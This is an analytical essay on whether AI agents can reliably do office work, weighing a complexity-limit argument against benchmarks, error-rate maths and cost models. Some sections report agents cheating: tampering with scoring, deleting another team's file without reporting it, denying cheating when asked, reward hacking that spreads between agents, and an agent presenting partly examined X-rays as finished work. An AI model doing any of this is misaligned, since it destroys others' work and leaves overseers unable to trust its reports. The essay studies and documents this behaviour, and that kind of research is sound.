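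Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study of specifications that LLMs wrote for Verus, a tool for proving that programs are correct. Some of the specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. LLM judges caught three-quarters of these failures, which is far better than the Sikkas' general claim would suggest, but a bank or a hospital would want a stricter check. The figure doesn't show whether the judges missed the rest because they had misunderstood the same things as the LLMs that wrote the specifications, or for other reasons.

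### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent's own report that it has finished is weaker evidence than a review, because some agents cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat in ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

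Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but it would have passed a check of the free space.

The choice of model matters a great deal, but even the lowest rate would mean eight cases of cheating in every 1,000 tasks if a company's work offered the same opportunities. Asking the agent afterwards may not reveal them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

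Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated.

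Review by another AI model reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of agents still cheated. The reviewer was right to reject the cheat, but the rejected work stayed in the shared record, where other agents could copy it, so a company that uses agents to check one another may also need to hide rejected work from them. The cheating carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

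## Whether office work lies beyond the limit

Premise 5 is that the valuable office work companies want to automate lies past the limit. That depends on what "complex" means. In Sikka and Sikka's theorem, it refers to how fast the number of computational steps grows with the input. Most office work is hard for other reasons, which also explain most of the mistakes agents made in 2026.

### Three meanings of "complex"

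The theorem uses "complex" in the narrowest sense, which concerns how quickly the computation grows with the size of the task. Finding the shortest delivery route is complex in this sense because each extra stop more than doubles the work of the Held–Karp method. The number of instructions in a task and the expertise it requires don't affect whether it qualifies.

Other tasks are complex because they have many stages. To set up a new supplier, a clerk may have to collect a form, confirm the bank details, run a credit check, get two approvals and send a letter. Each stage takes almost no computation. The difficulty is keeping track of what has been done and getting every stage right, since each one is another chance to make a mistake.

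A task can also be complex because it requires judgement, or knowledge that the worker doesn't have. Whether to give a late-paying customer another month is a short question with hardly any arithmetic in it, but the answer may depend on a phone call that nobody wrote down, and a faster computer would not supply that missing information.

The news reports mostly used the second and third meanings. The Register's "multi-step tasks" have many stages. Gizmodo's article was about agents working without supervision, which depends heavily on judgement, and Landymore's "functional work" covers nearly everything people are paid to do.

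| Task | Computation as the input grows | Stages | Judgement or missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | Small | About a dozen | What the traveller would prefer |
| Filing taxes | Small | Many | How the rules apply to unusual income |
| Closing the monthly accounts | Small to moderate | Very many | Estimates, such as which debts customers will pay |
| Scheduling airline crews | Exponential, for the cheapest possible schedule | Few | Some, such as what staff will consider fair |
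| Writing a legal memo | Small | Several | Most of the work |
| Running a nuclear plant | Small for routine control, potentially enormous for proving the control software safe | Very many | What to do in a rare emergency |

The Sikkas write that agents' tasks "can clearly" exceed the limit, but they don't calculate whether booking a trip or filing a tax return does.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest trip from 60 outbound flights, 40 hotels and 60 return flights. The number of steps needed to compare all 144,000 combinations grows with the cube of the length of the lists, so the theorem, read literally, would apply. But if the prices simply add up, the agent only has to read 160 prices and pick the lowest on each list. Some fares have rules about how they combine, which makes them much harder to price, but reservation systems already do that part. Even comparing all 144,000 combinations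 would be far below the ceiling of N²·d. At 20 tokens per option, N is 3,200, and with a d of 3,072 the ceiling is about 31 billion.

Much of the computation in monthly accounts is matching. If a company has 5,000 lines on its bank statement and 5,000 entries in its ledger, comparing every line with every entry takes 25 million steps, and sorting both lists first takes far fewer. Comparing the items on a list in pairs can't exceed N²·d, because it takes about n² steps for n items and N is always larger than n. A payment that could cover any combination of 40 invoices is an exception, but most payments come with a reference number.

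The number of ways to file a tax return can also grow exponentially with the number of options. A household with ten yes-or-no options has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to file. Tax software can try them all in an instant because the number of options stays small. Deciding whether a spare bedroom counts as an office is usually harder than checking all the combinations.

Crew scheduling is different, and the Sikkas are right that it can take exponential time. A planner starts with a list of flight sequences that begin and end at a crew's home airport and obey the rules on rest. The task is to choose the cheapest set of sequences that covers every flight. Just 100 sequences give about 10³⁰ possible sets, and a large airline has many more sequences. Airlines have scheduled crews with optimisation software for decades, and they accept a good schedule without proof that it is the cheapest. An agent would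 presumably use the same software.

Running a nuclear plant is a poor example of the theorem, though Landymore reported that Vishal Sikka agreed people should forget about AI agents doing it. Routine control consists mostly of simple calculations repeated many times a second. The usual reasons for keeping an LLM away from a reactor are that mistakes could be catastrophic and that an emergency may be unlike anything in its training. However, proving that the control software can never reach a dangerous state is the kind of verification problem the Sikkas describe.

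So premise 5 is true of some optimisation and verification problems, but false of most of the other work in the table. A defender could reply that the money is in the hard problems. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will be concentrated in a few sectors. Their eleven fields include chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, but not government, real estate or insurance. Arranging the parts of a chip is a huge optimisation problem, so if they are right about the money, more of the valuable work may involve heavy computation than the table suggests. But chip designers also have specialised software for this, and the eleven fields include law, where computation is rarely the obstacle.

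### The same argument applied to people

A human brain also does a limited amount of work per second. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is at the high end of published estimates, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over a career of 80,000 working hours. A round trip through 40 cities has about 10⁴⁶ possible routes, far too many for a dispatcher to compare in a lifetime, but dispatchers can still plan delivery routes every day without comparing them all.

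Medical diagnosis and treatment, stated as a formal problem, is also NP-complete, according to a 2021 proof cited in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026). This puts it among the hardest problems in NP, alongside the invoice problem. Doctors can still treat patients because the proof is about finding the right answer in every possible case as the cases get larger, whereas a doctor sees one patient at a time, and most patients have a common condition.

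People manage by using software, such as a route planner, and rules of thumb, such as visiting the stops in one part of town before crossing the river. They also stop when an answer is good enough, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing". According to Yin and Feng, skilled engineers quickly estimate how difficult a job is, begin with a minimal plan and look further only if it fails.

A limit on computation does not by itself rule out AI agents doing office work, because the people who do it now have such limits too. Very few jobs require the exact best answer in every case, so failing to find it every time does not show that an agent cannot do the job.

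The Sikkas could reasonably reply that people usually know what they haven't done. A dispatcher who plans a 40-stop route in ten minutes knows that it is decent but probably not the shortest. An LLM might claim that its route is the shortest, which the Sikkas would count as a hallucination.

An agent did something similar in a task from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). Two readers had each drawn a box around an area of collapsed lung on nine chest X-rays, and the agent had to decide which box was better on each. It handed in all nine decisions in the correct format, but had examined only a few of the images in detail. For later cases it relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb, which a colleague who saw only the finished files would have had no reason to suspect. It scored 0.33 out of 1.

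Examining nine X-rays takes little computation, though, and the agent could have looked at every one. The reply is therefore a fair warning about agents that present unfinished work as finished, but N²·d doesn't explain why they do it. There is also little evidence on whether agents recognise tasks that are too hard for them. Yin and Feng argue that agents are bad at judging difficulty, but they studied the opposite mistake, in which an agent rereads much of a project before making a two-line change. In their simulator, an agent that started with a small plan and expanded it only when a check failed cut costs by 85% without reducing the success rate. The simulator assumes the agent can make every edit, so it can't show what happens when a task is too hard for the agent.

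### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task agents can complete. Its unit is the time horizon, which it finds in three stages:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

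*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published on 20 November. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model itself may need much less time. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

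The trend is better established than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong writer, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

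Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, and models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. This training is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

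The figures from inside AI companies are also much lower than the benchmark trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work with estimates based on METR's chart. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from converting that index into horizons. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark. This seems plausible, because someone preparing a benchmark task has to write down what the worker needs to know.

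These hours do not measure computational complexity. Copying 300 paper forms into a database might take a person 27 hours, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of forms. A long horizon is therefore evidence that agents can handle many stages, but it does not refute the theorem. It does count against Landymore's remark that agents fail above a "pretty low" level of complexity, if complexity there means the length of a job.

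### Scores on professional work

A widely reported result of July 2026 came from the office benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest ones, the average across all agents was 2.6%.

Sun and colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, collected projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from finance and law to animation. For each task, engineers set up a virtual computer with the input files and necessary software. The agent gets a description of the task and up to five hours to complete it. A program usually compares its work with a hidden reference. In one manufacturing task, for example, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. It scores zero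 if the tool would collide with the part. Otherwise, its score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the reference. The agent passes a task only if it gets full marks.

The figures in the current version of the paper are somewhat lower than those PYMNTS reported. Codex with GPT-5.5 is still first, at 24.0%, and the average on the hardest tier is below 1%.

| Tier | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5, passed | Average score | Claude Code with Fable 5, passed | Average score |
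|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 | 34.3% | 63.4 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 | 20.9% | 34.1 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2 | 0% | 5.2 |

The tiers changed between versions, and the easiest one grew from 59 tasks to 67, so the agents probably didn't get worse. The full collection has 1,490 tasks, but these results come from a public set of about 150. The pass rate on the hardest tier is low partly because the researchers reserved that tier for tasks that most agents fail completely. Agents also earned substantial partial credit. On the easiest tier, Codex passed 38% of the tasks but averaged 65 out of 100, so much of its failed work was partly right. The value of that work depends on how much time a person would need to find and fix the errors.

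Newer models do much better on another benchmark, APEX-Agents. According to *ShellBench* (2026), agents carry out its 480 investment banking, consulting and law tasks in a set of realistic files, and an LLM grades the results against a list of requirements. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Opus 5.5 also has the top score on Mercor's separate accounting benchmark, 61.8%. These tasks take people hours and use spreadsheets, documents and accounting software, so they are close to what most people mean by office work. Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers. Its leaderboards don't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

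The best model scored only 12% on GDPx when the benchmark came out on 2 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published later that month, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks, though the model did badly at software engineering.

Two other well-known benchmarks rely on human experts. GDPval has about 200 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare each AI product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses about 250 freelance projects from the online marketplace Upwork. Its main measure is the automation rate, which is based on experts' assessments of complete work products, according to *Work Agents* (2026). Because the benchmarks are scored differently, their percentages are not comparable. An agent's flawed spreadsheet can win a comparison on GDPval if the professional's is worse, but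 the same flaw could make the agent fail the task in *Agents' Last Exam*.

An employer's own standard may be stricter than any of these. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

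### Why agents fail

Sun and colleagues examined why runs failed for one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They used one language model to analyze the records of each failed run and another to sort the analyses into categories.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy, including breaking explicit instructions | 30% |
| Missing specialist knowledge | 25% |
| Stopped early or left out part of the work | 17% |
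| Output in the wrong format or place | 10% |
| Errors in code, logic or calculation | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble operating graphical programs | 4% |

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is the main problem, but their figures only partly support this. The model that classified the failures was instructed to choose missing knowledge whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake. Even with this generous definition, it put only a quarter of the failures in that category. Choosing the wrong approach was more common. In either case, the agent mostly failed before the amount of calculation could matter.

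The evidence has two weaknesses as a test of the Sikkas' argument. It comes from an older model, and it has no category for tasks that needed too much computation, which might include some of the runs that stopped early. The table also excludes runs that reached the five-hour limit, but across all agents these made up only 3.8% of runs overall and 6.4% of those on the hardest tier.

Success rates in METR's data fall as tasks get longer, but not at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A person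 may spend longer on a task simply because there is more to read or type, which is little trouble for an LLM.

Missing or misleading context is harder to measure, but designers of office benchmarks build it into their tasks. *ShellBench* describes two examples. One sets 600 business procedures across 47 simulated applications and adds misleading records, as well as company rules that the agent has to follow. The other has large folders in which some files exist in several old versions. An agent that uses last year's price list can send the customer the wrong invoice even if all its calculations are correct.

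### What a fixed ceiling would predict

If the N²·d limit were what held agents back, their failures should depend on how much computation a job requires. An agent would do a job correctly up to a certain size and fail beyond it, and better training would not move that point unless the model also became wider. Agents should score lowest in the fields that require the most computation.

The scores in *Agents' Last Exam* show nearly the reverse. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, averaging roughly 55 to 85 out of 100. Business and legal tasks came next, at 50 to 55, and education was last, below 25. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get more training on work that resembles programming. The agents in these tests could also run software, which would hide a limit on the LLM itself, but the agents that companies buy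 can run software too.

Some tasks in the hardest tier take a lot of computation, such as simulating how silicon absorbs light or laying out a computer chip. Others don't, such as checking merger documents for consistency or translating a manuscript in Yi, a language of southern China.

One result fits the Sikkas' view better. Using more tokens did not reliably improve the scores. With Opus 4.7, one agent used about 1.37 billion tokens across the whole set and scored 40.5, while another used 460 million and scored 41.8. This would happen if premise 2 were true, but it would also happen if the agents lacked a fact or had chosen the wrong plan, and the table of causes makes the second explanation likelier.

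Scores have also risen between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, from 65.8% to 73.5% on APEX-Agents and from 54.5% to 61.8% in accounting. The margins of error overlap, so neither increase is certain, but METR's trend is much clearer. Suppose that METR's tasks were cubic, that the time people need grew in proportion to n, and that models were working at their ceiling. Since n³ exceeds N²·d only when n is larger than d, a horizon that grows tenfold a year would require d to grow just as fast. But d was 12,288 in GPT-3 in 2020 and only 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

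Progress of this kind can't rule out a limit, because a model can improve for years before it reaches one. A direct test would give an agent the same job at increasing sizes, such as closing the accounts for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 transactions, with all the information it needs each time. The puzzle studies did this with the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy collapsed on puzzles far below the N²·d limit.

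## Reliability, and when an imperfect agent still pays

Premise 6 is that agents cannot do valuable office work reliably. Its best-known source is Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired that "There is no way they can be reliable", which combines three different complaints. An agent may be unable to do a task at all, it may sometimes get the task wrong at an unknown rate, or it may get the task wrong at a known rate, such as one time in 50. The Sikkas' theorem is about inability, but most complaints about agents are about occasional mistakes. A company that knows how often the mistakes happen and what they cost can decide whether to accept them.

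### How errors multiply

Engineers often give a reason for doubting agents that is unrelated to computational complexity. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing an n-step job is pⁿ.

| Right per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
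| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99%, with checks that repair 95% of errors | 99% | 95% | 61% |

In *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Jacobs reports a version of this argument from Utkarsh Kanwat, who has worked on more than a dozen agent systems. Kanwat assumed 95% reliability per step, which he thought optimistic for the models of 2025, and called the result "mathematical reality". He wanted at least 99.9% reliability for a whole job. For a 20-step job, that allows about one mistake in every 20,000 steps.

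This is a different argument from the Sikkas', although both use mathematics to reach a similar conclusion. Copying 1,000 names is a linear task, far below any version of the complexity limit, but an agent with a 99% chance of copying each name correctly would almost never produce a perfect list. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an agent can finish, but it would not change the Sikkas' limit.

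Checking each step makes a long task much more reliable. If a check after each step catches and repairs 95% of mistakes, a step that used to go wrong one time in 100 now goes wrong one time in 2,000. The chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 95%. Kanwat, the engineer who called the problem mathematical reality, still builds agents and does something similar in his own systems. He divides a job into three to five steps, verifies each one separately, and includes points where the system can undo its work or a person has to confirm it.

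### When errors are not independent

In practice, mistakes cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right overall, making no mistakes on half of its jobs and getting 98% of steps right on the other half. If each job takes 100 steps, the agent finishes all of the easy jobs and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% in total, while the formula would predict 37%. A company that could recognise the hard jobs in advance would do better still by giving them to people.

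Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Snowballing doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, because the first mistake has already spoiled it, but it does more harm in jobs where one mistake is tolerable but five are not. The result also suggests that a check works better if it starts afresh, without the text that led to the mistake, though these models are now very old.

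The last row of the table also assumes that the checks don't share the agent's misunderstandings. A second LLM used as a check might share them, and a job that began with a shared misunderstanding would fail every time, no matter how many such checks followed.

The formula also underestimates an agent's chance of success on some jobs, because it assumes that any mistake ruins the whole job. An agent whose payment request fails can read the error message and try again, and a typo in a memo rarely matters.

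### A million steps without a mistake

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab tested how far error correction can go. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they took the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs just over a million moves. An agent that made one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes along the way. Their system handles each move as follows:

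1. It makes a separate call to the model, with a prompt that contains the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or reaches a limit of 750 tokens.
4. It repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then passes the new position on to the next move.

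The voting works much like a gambler's run of wins and losses. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a lead of three leaves about one wrong decision in a billion. The chance of a perfect game is practically zero without voting, 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job needs just a few more votes per step.

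The system made no mistakes with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that writes no reasoning tokens before its answer. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1-mini would be much cheaper, even with the cost of the extra votes.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. The researchers expected the first two votes to both be wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole game. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, which suggests that a model's reasoning has gone wrong when it writes at length about a simple move. Discarding such answers removed some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

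The task suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each move had one right answer, which let the software compare votes exactly, and everything the model needed fitted into a short prompt. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and calculate how many votes they would need.

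Some office work has steps like these, such as deciding whether a payment matches an invoice number. Estimating whether a customer will ever pay is different, because the model may repeat the same misunderstanding each time it is asked. If six answers in ten share that misunderstanding, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 60% for asking once. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems people can divide into small enough steps. But their experiment refutes the idea that a model's error rate must ruin any long job, because the LLM worked out every move and the software around it only filtered and counted the answers.

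### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. Landymore contrasted this OpenAI account with the Sikkas' paper.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can only guess a stranger's birthday if it hasn't seen it. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already shown that a model whose probabilities match its training data will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala found no such statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or on facts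 that appear repeatedly.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday improves the expected score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's article on the research, gives an example from a test of factual questions:

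| Response | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

According to the article, accuracy "will never reach 100%" because no model could find the answers to some questions. The article also claims that hallucinations are avoidable, which is consistent because a model can decline to answer. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the other 40 has an accuracy of 60% and no hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that uses a list of stored answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use, and somebody else would have to do the work it declined.

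They also name computational difficulty as one cause of errors. Their example is a request to decrypt a message, where "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. A model can give the same reply to a task past the Sikkas' limit instead of falsely reporting that it has done the task.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, reports a test of a simple way to make models more cautious. Each model answered a question twice, then declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Over 4,326 factual questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That would be a good trade for most businesses, but it would lower the model's place on a leaderboard.

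The researchers also told the models the scoring rules in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Being able to abstain therefore helps an agent only to the extent that it can judge its chances of being right.

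### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Other researchers have proved that no model can be right about everything. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, imagine a numbered list of all models and a numbered list of all questions. They define the right answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 gives, the right answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 gives, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. They extend this to infinitely many wrong answers for each model. (The formula in that proof in fact gives only one per model, but a list that keeps returning to every model would repair it.)

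Another of their theorems uses Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. It follows that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could attach a list of corrections, and the combination would do what Turing proved impossible. The theorem doesn't cover a model that can say it is unsure, because it requires a yes or a no each time.

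These proofs show that failures exist, but not that they are common. A calculator that failed only on powers of ten would fail on infinitely many numbers, but on just seven of the first million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. In their first proof, Mohsin and colleagues choose the right answers to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't estimate how often an agent will misread an invoice.

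### Error rates in late 2026

Measured error rates have fallen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, released its benchmark of difficult factual questions in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). The company had removed questions that had become too easy, so the models probably improved more than the scores show.

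The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 17% for the best model in Artificial Analysis' results from April. Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 93% of the time.

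Recalling obscure facts is only a small part of office work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weak spots are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one user's impression, but it fits the evidence that agents now fail more often by choosing a poor strategy than by making things up.

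Scores on whole jobs also need careful reading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements on the research group's own work. That doesn't mean they got 65% of the jobs right.

### The cost of automating one task

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent should take over a task that its staff do now. It needs six figures:

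- H, the cost of having staff do the task;
- c, the cost of running the agent;
- k, the cost of checking the result;
- p, the share of results that the agent gets right;
- q, the share of wrong results that the check catches;
- L, the loss from a wrong result that the check misses.

The company pays c and k every time. The agent gets a share 1 − p of the tasks wrong. When the check catches the mistake, staff do the task again at cost H, and when it doesn't, the company loses L. The average cost per task is therefore:

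c + k + (1 − p)·q·H + (1 − p)·(1 − q)·L

Suppose, using invented figures, that H is $100, c is $4, k is $15, and p and q are both 0.9. For 100 tasks, the company pays $1,900 to run the agent and check its work. Ten results are wrong. The check catches nine, which cost $900 to redo, and misses one. The total is $2,800 plus one loss of L, compared with $10,000 for staff. Per task, the agent costs $28 + 0.01L, so it is cheaper than staff if L is below $7,200.

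Without checks, the cost is $4 + 0.1L, and the agent is cheaper only while L is below $960.

| Loss from a missed error | Agent without checks | Agent with checks | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 | $29 | $100 |
| $1,000 | $104 | $38 | $100 |
| $5,000 | $504 | $78 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $1,004 | $128 | $100 |

When L is below about $267, the check costs more than it saves.

The formula shows why inability and unreliability are different problems. If the agent can never do the task, p is zero and the cost with checks is $109 + 0.1L, which is always more than staff would cost. An agent that is right half the time costs $64 + 0.05L with the same checks. Few people would call it reliable, but it would still save money wherever a missed error costs less than $720.

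An agent can do part of the checker's job by declining tasks it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it hands 15 of every 100 tasks back to staff, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong. Without any other check, the cost per task is $19 + 0.02L, and the threshold rises from $960 to $4,050.

The running cost can be high. Kanwat found that a conversation of 100 turns with his prototype database agent cost between $50 and $100, because the model processed the whole conversation again at every turn. At $100, the agent would have no advantage even if it never made a mistake.

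### Human error

So far, the comparison has assumed that staff are always right. Suppose instead that they get 1% of tasks wrong and nobody notices. A task done by staff then costs $100 + 0.01L. The agent's cost rises slightly, to $28 + 0.0109L, because staff sometimes make mistakes when they redo its work. The threshold rises from $7,200 to $80,000. If staff get more than about 1.1% of tasks wrong, the agent with checks is cheaper whatever the loss, because it lets fewer errors through than staff do.

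Other corrections weaken the case for using the agent. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of good results adds $4.50 to the cost of each task and lowers the original threshold to $6,750. Staff may also take longer to fix a bad result than to do the task from scratch.

The hardest figures to obtain are p and q. If a company tests an agent on n tasks and finds no undetected errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1% would therefore take about 300 tasks with no undetected errors, and someone would have to examine them more thoroughly than the normal check does. The rate can also change when the supplier updates the model or the company's work changes.

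An average can also hide the worst outcome. A tired clerk misreads one form, but an agent that misunderstands a new tax rule may apply it wrongly to 10,000 forms before anyone notices. The company should then treat L as the cost of the whole batch.

### Filing papers and running nuclear plants

The Wired article contrasted two jobs for agents, filing papers and running nuclear power plants. Suppose a clerk files a document for $2, while an agent does it for five cents but puts 3% of documents in the wrong folder. If each misplaced document costs $10 in search time, the agent's average cost is 35 cents per document. A ten-cent check on every document would have to catch a third of the mistakes to pay for itself. Without the check, the agent remains cheaper than the clerk until a misplaced document costs $65.

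Errors in court filings can cost far more. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a US court fined two lawyers more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations. With a loss of that size, the agent in the $100 example would cost over $1,100 per task. To compete with error-free staff on cost, it could let through no more than about one serious error in 1,500 tasks. Software that looks up every citation could bring invented cases down to that level at little cost, but it wouldn't catch a bad legal argument. Voss also reports that Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented references.

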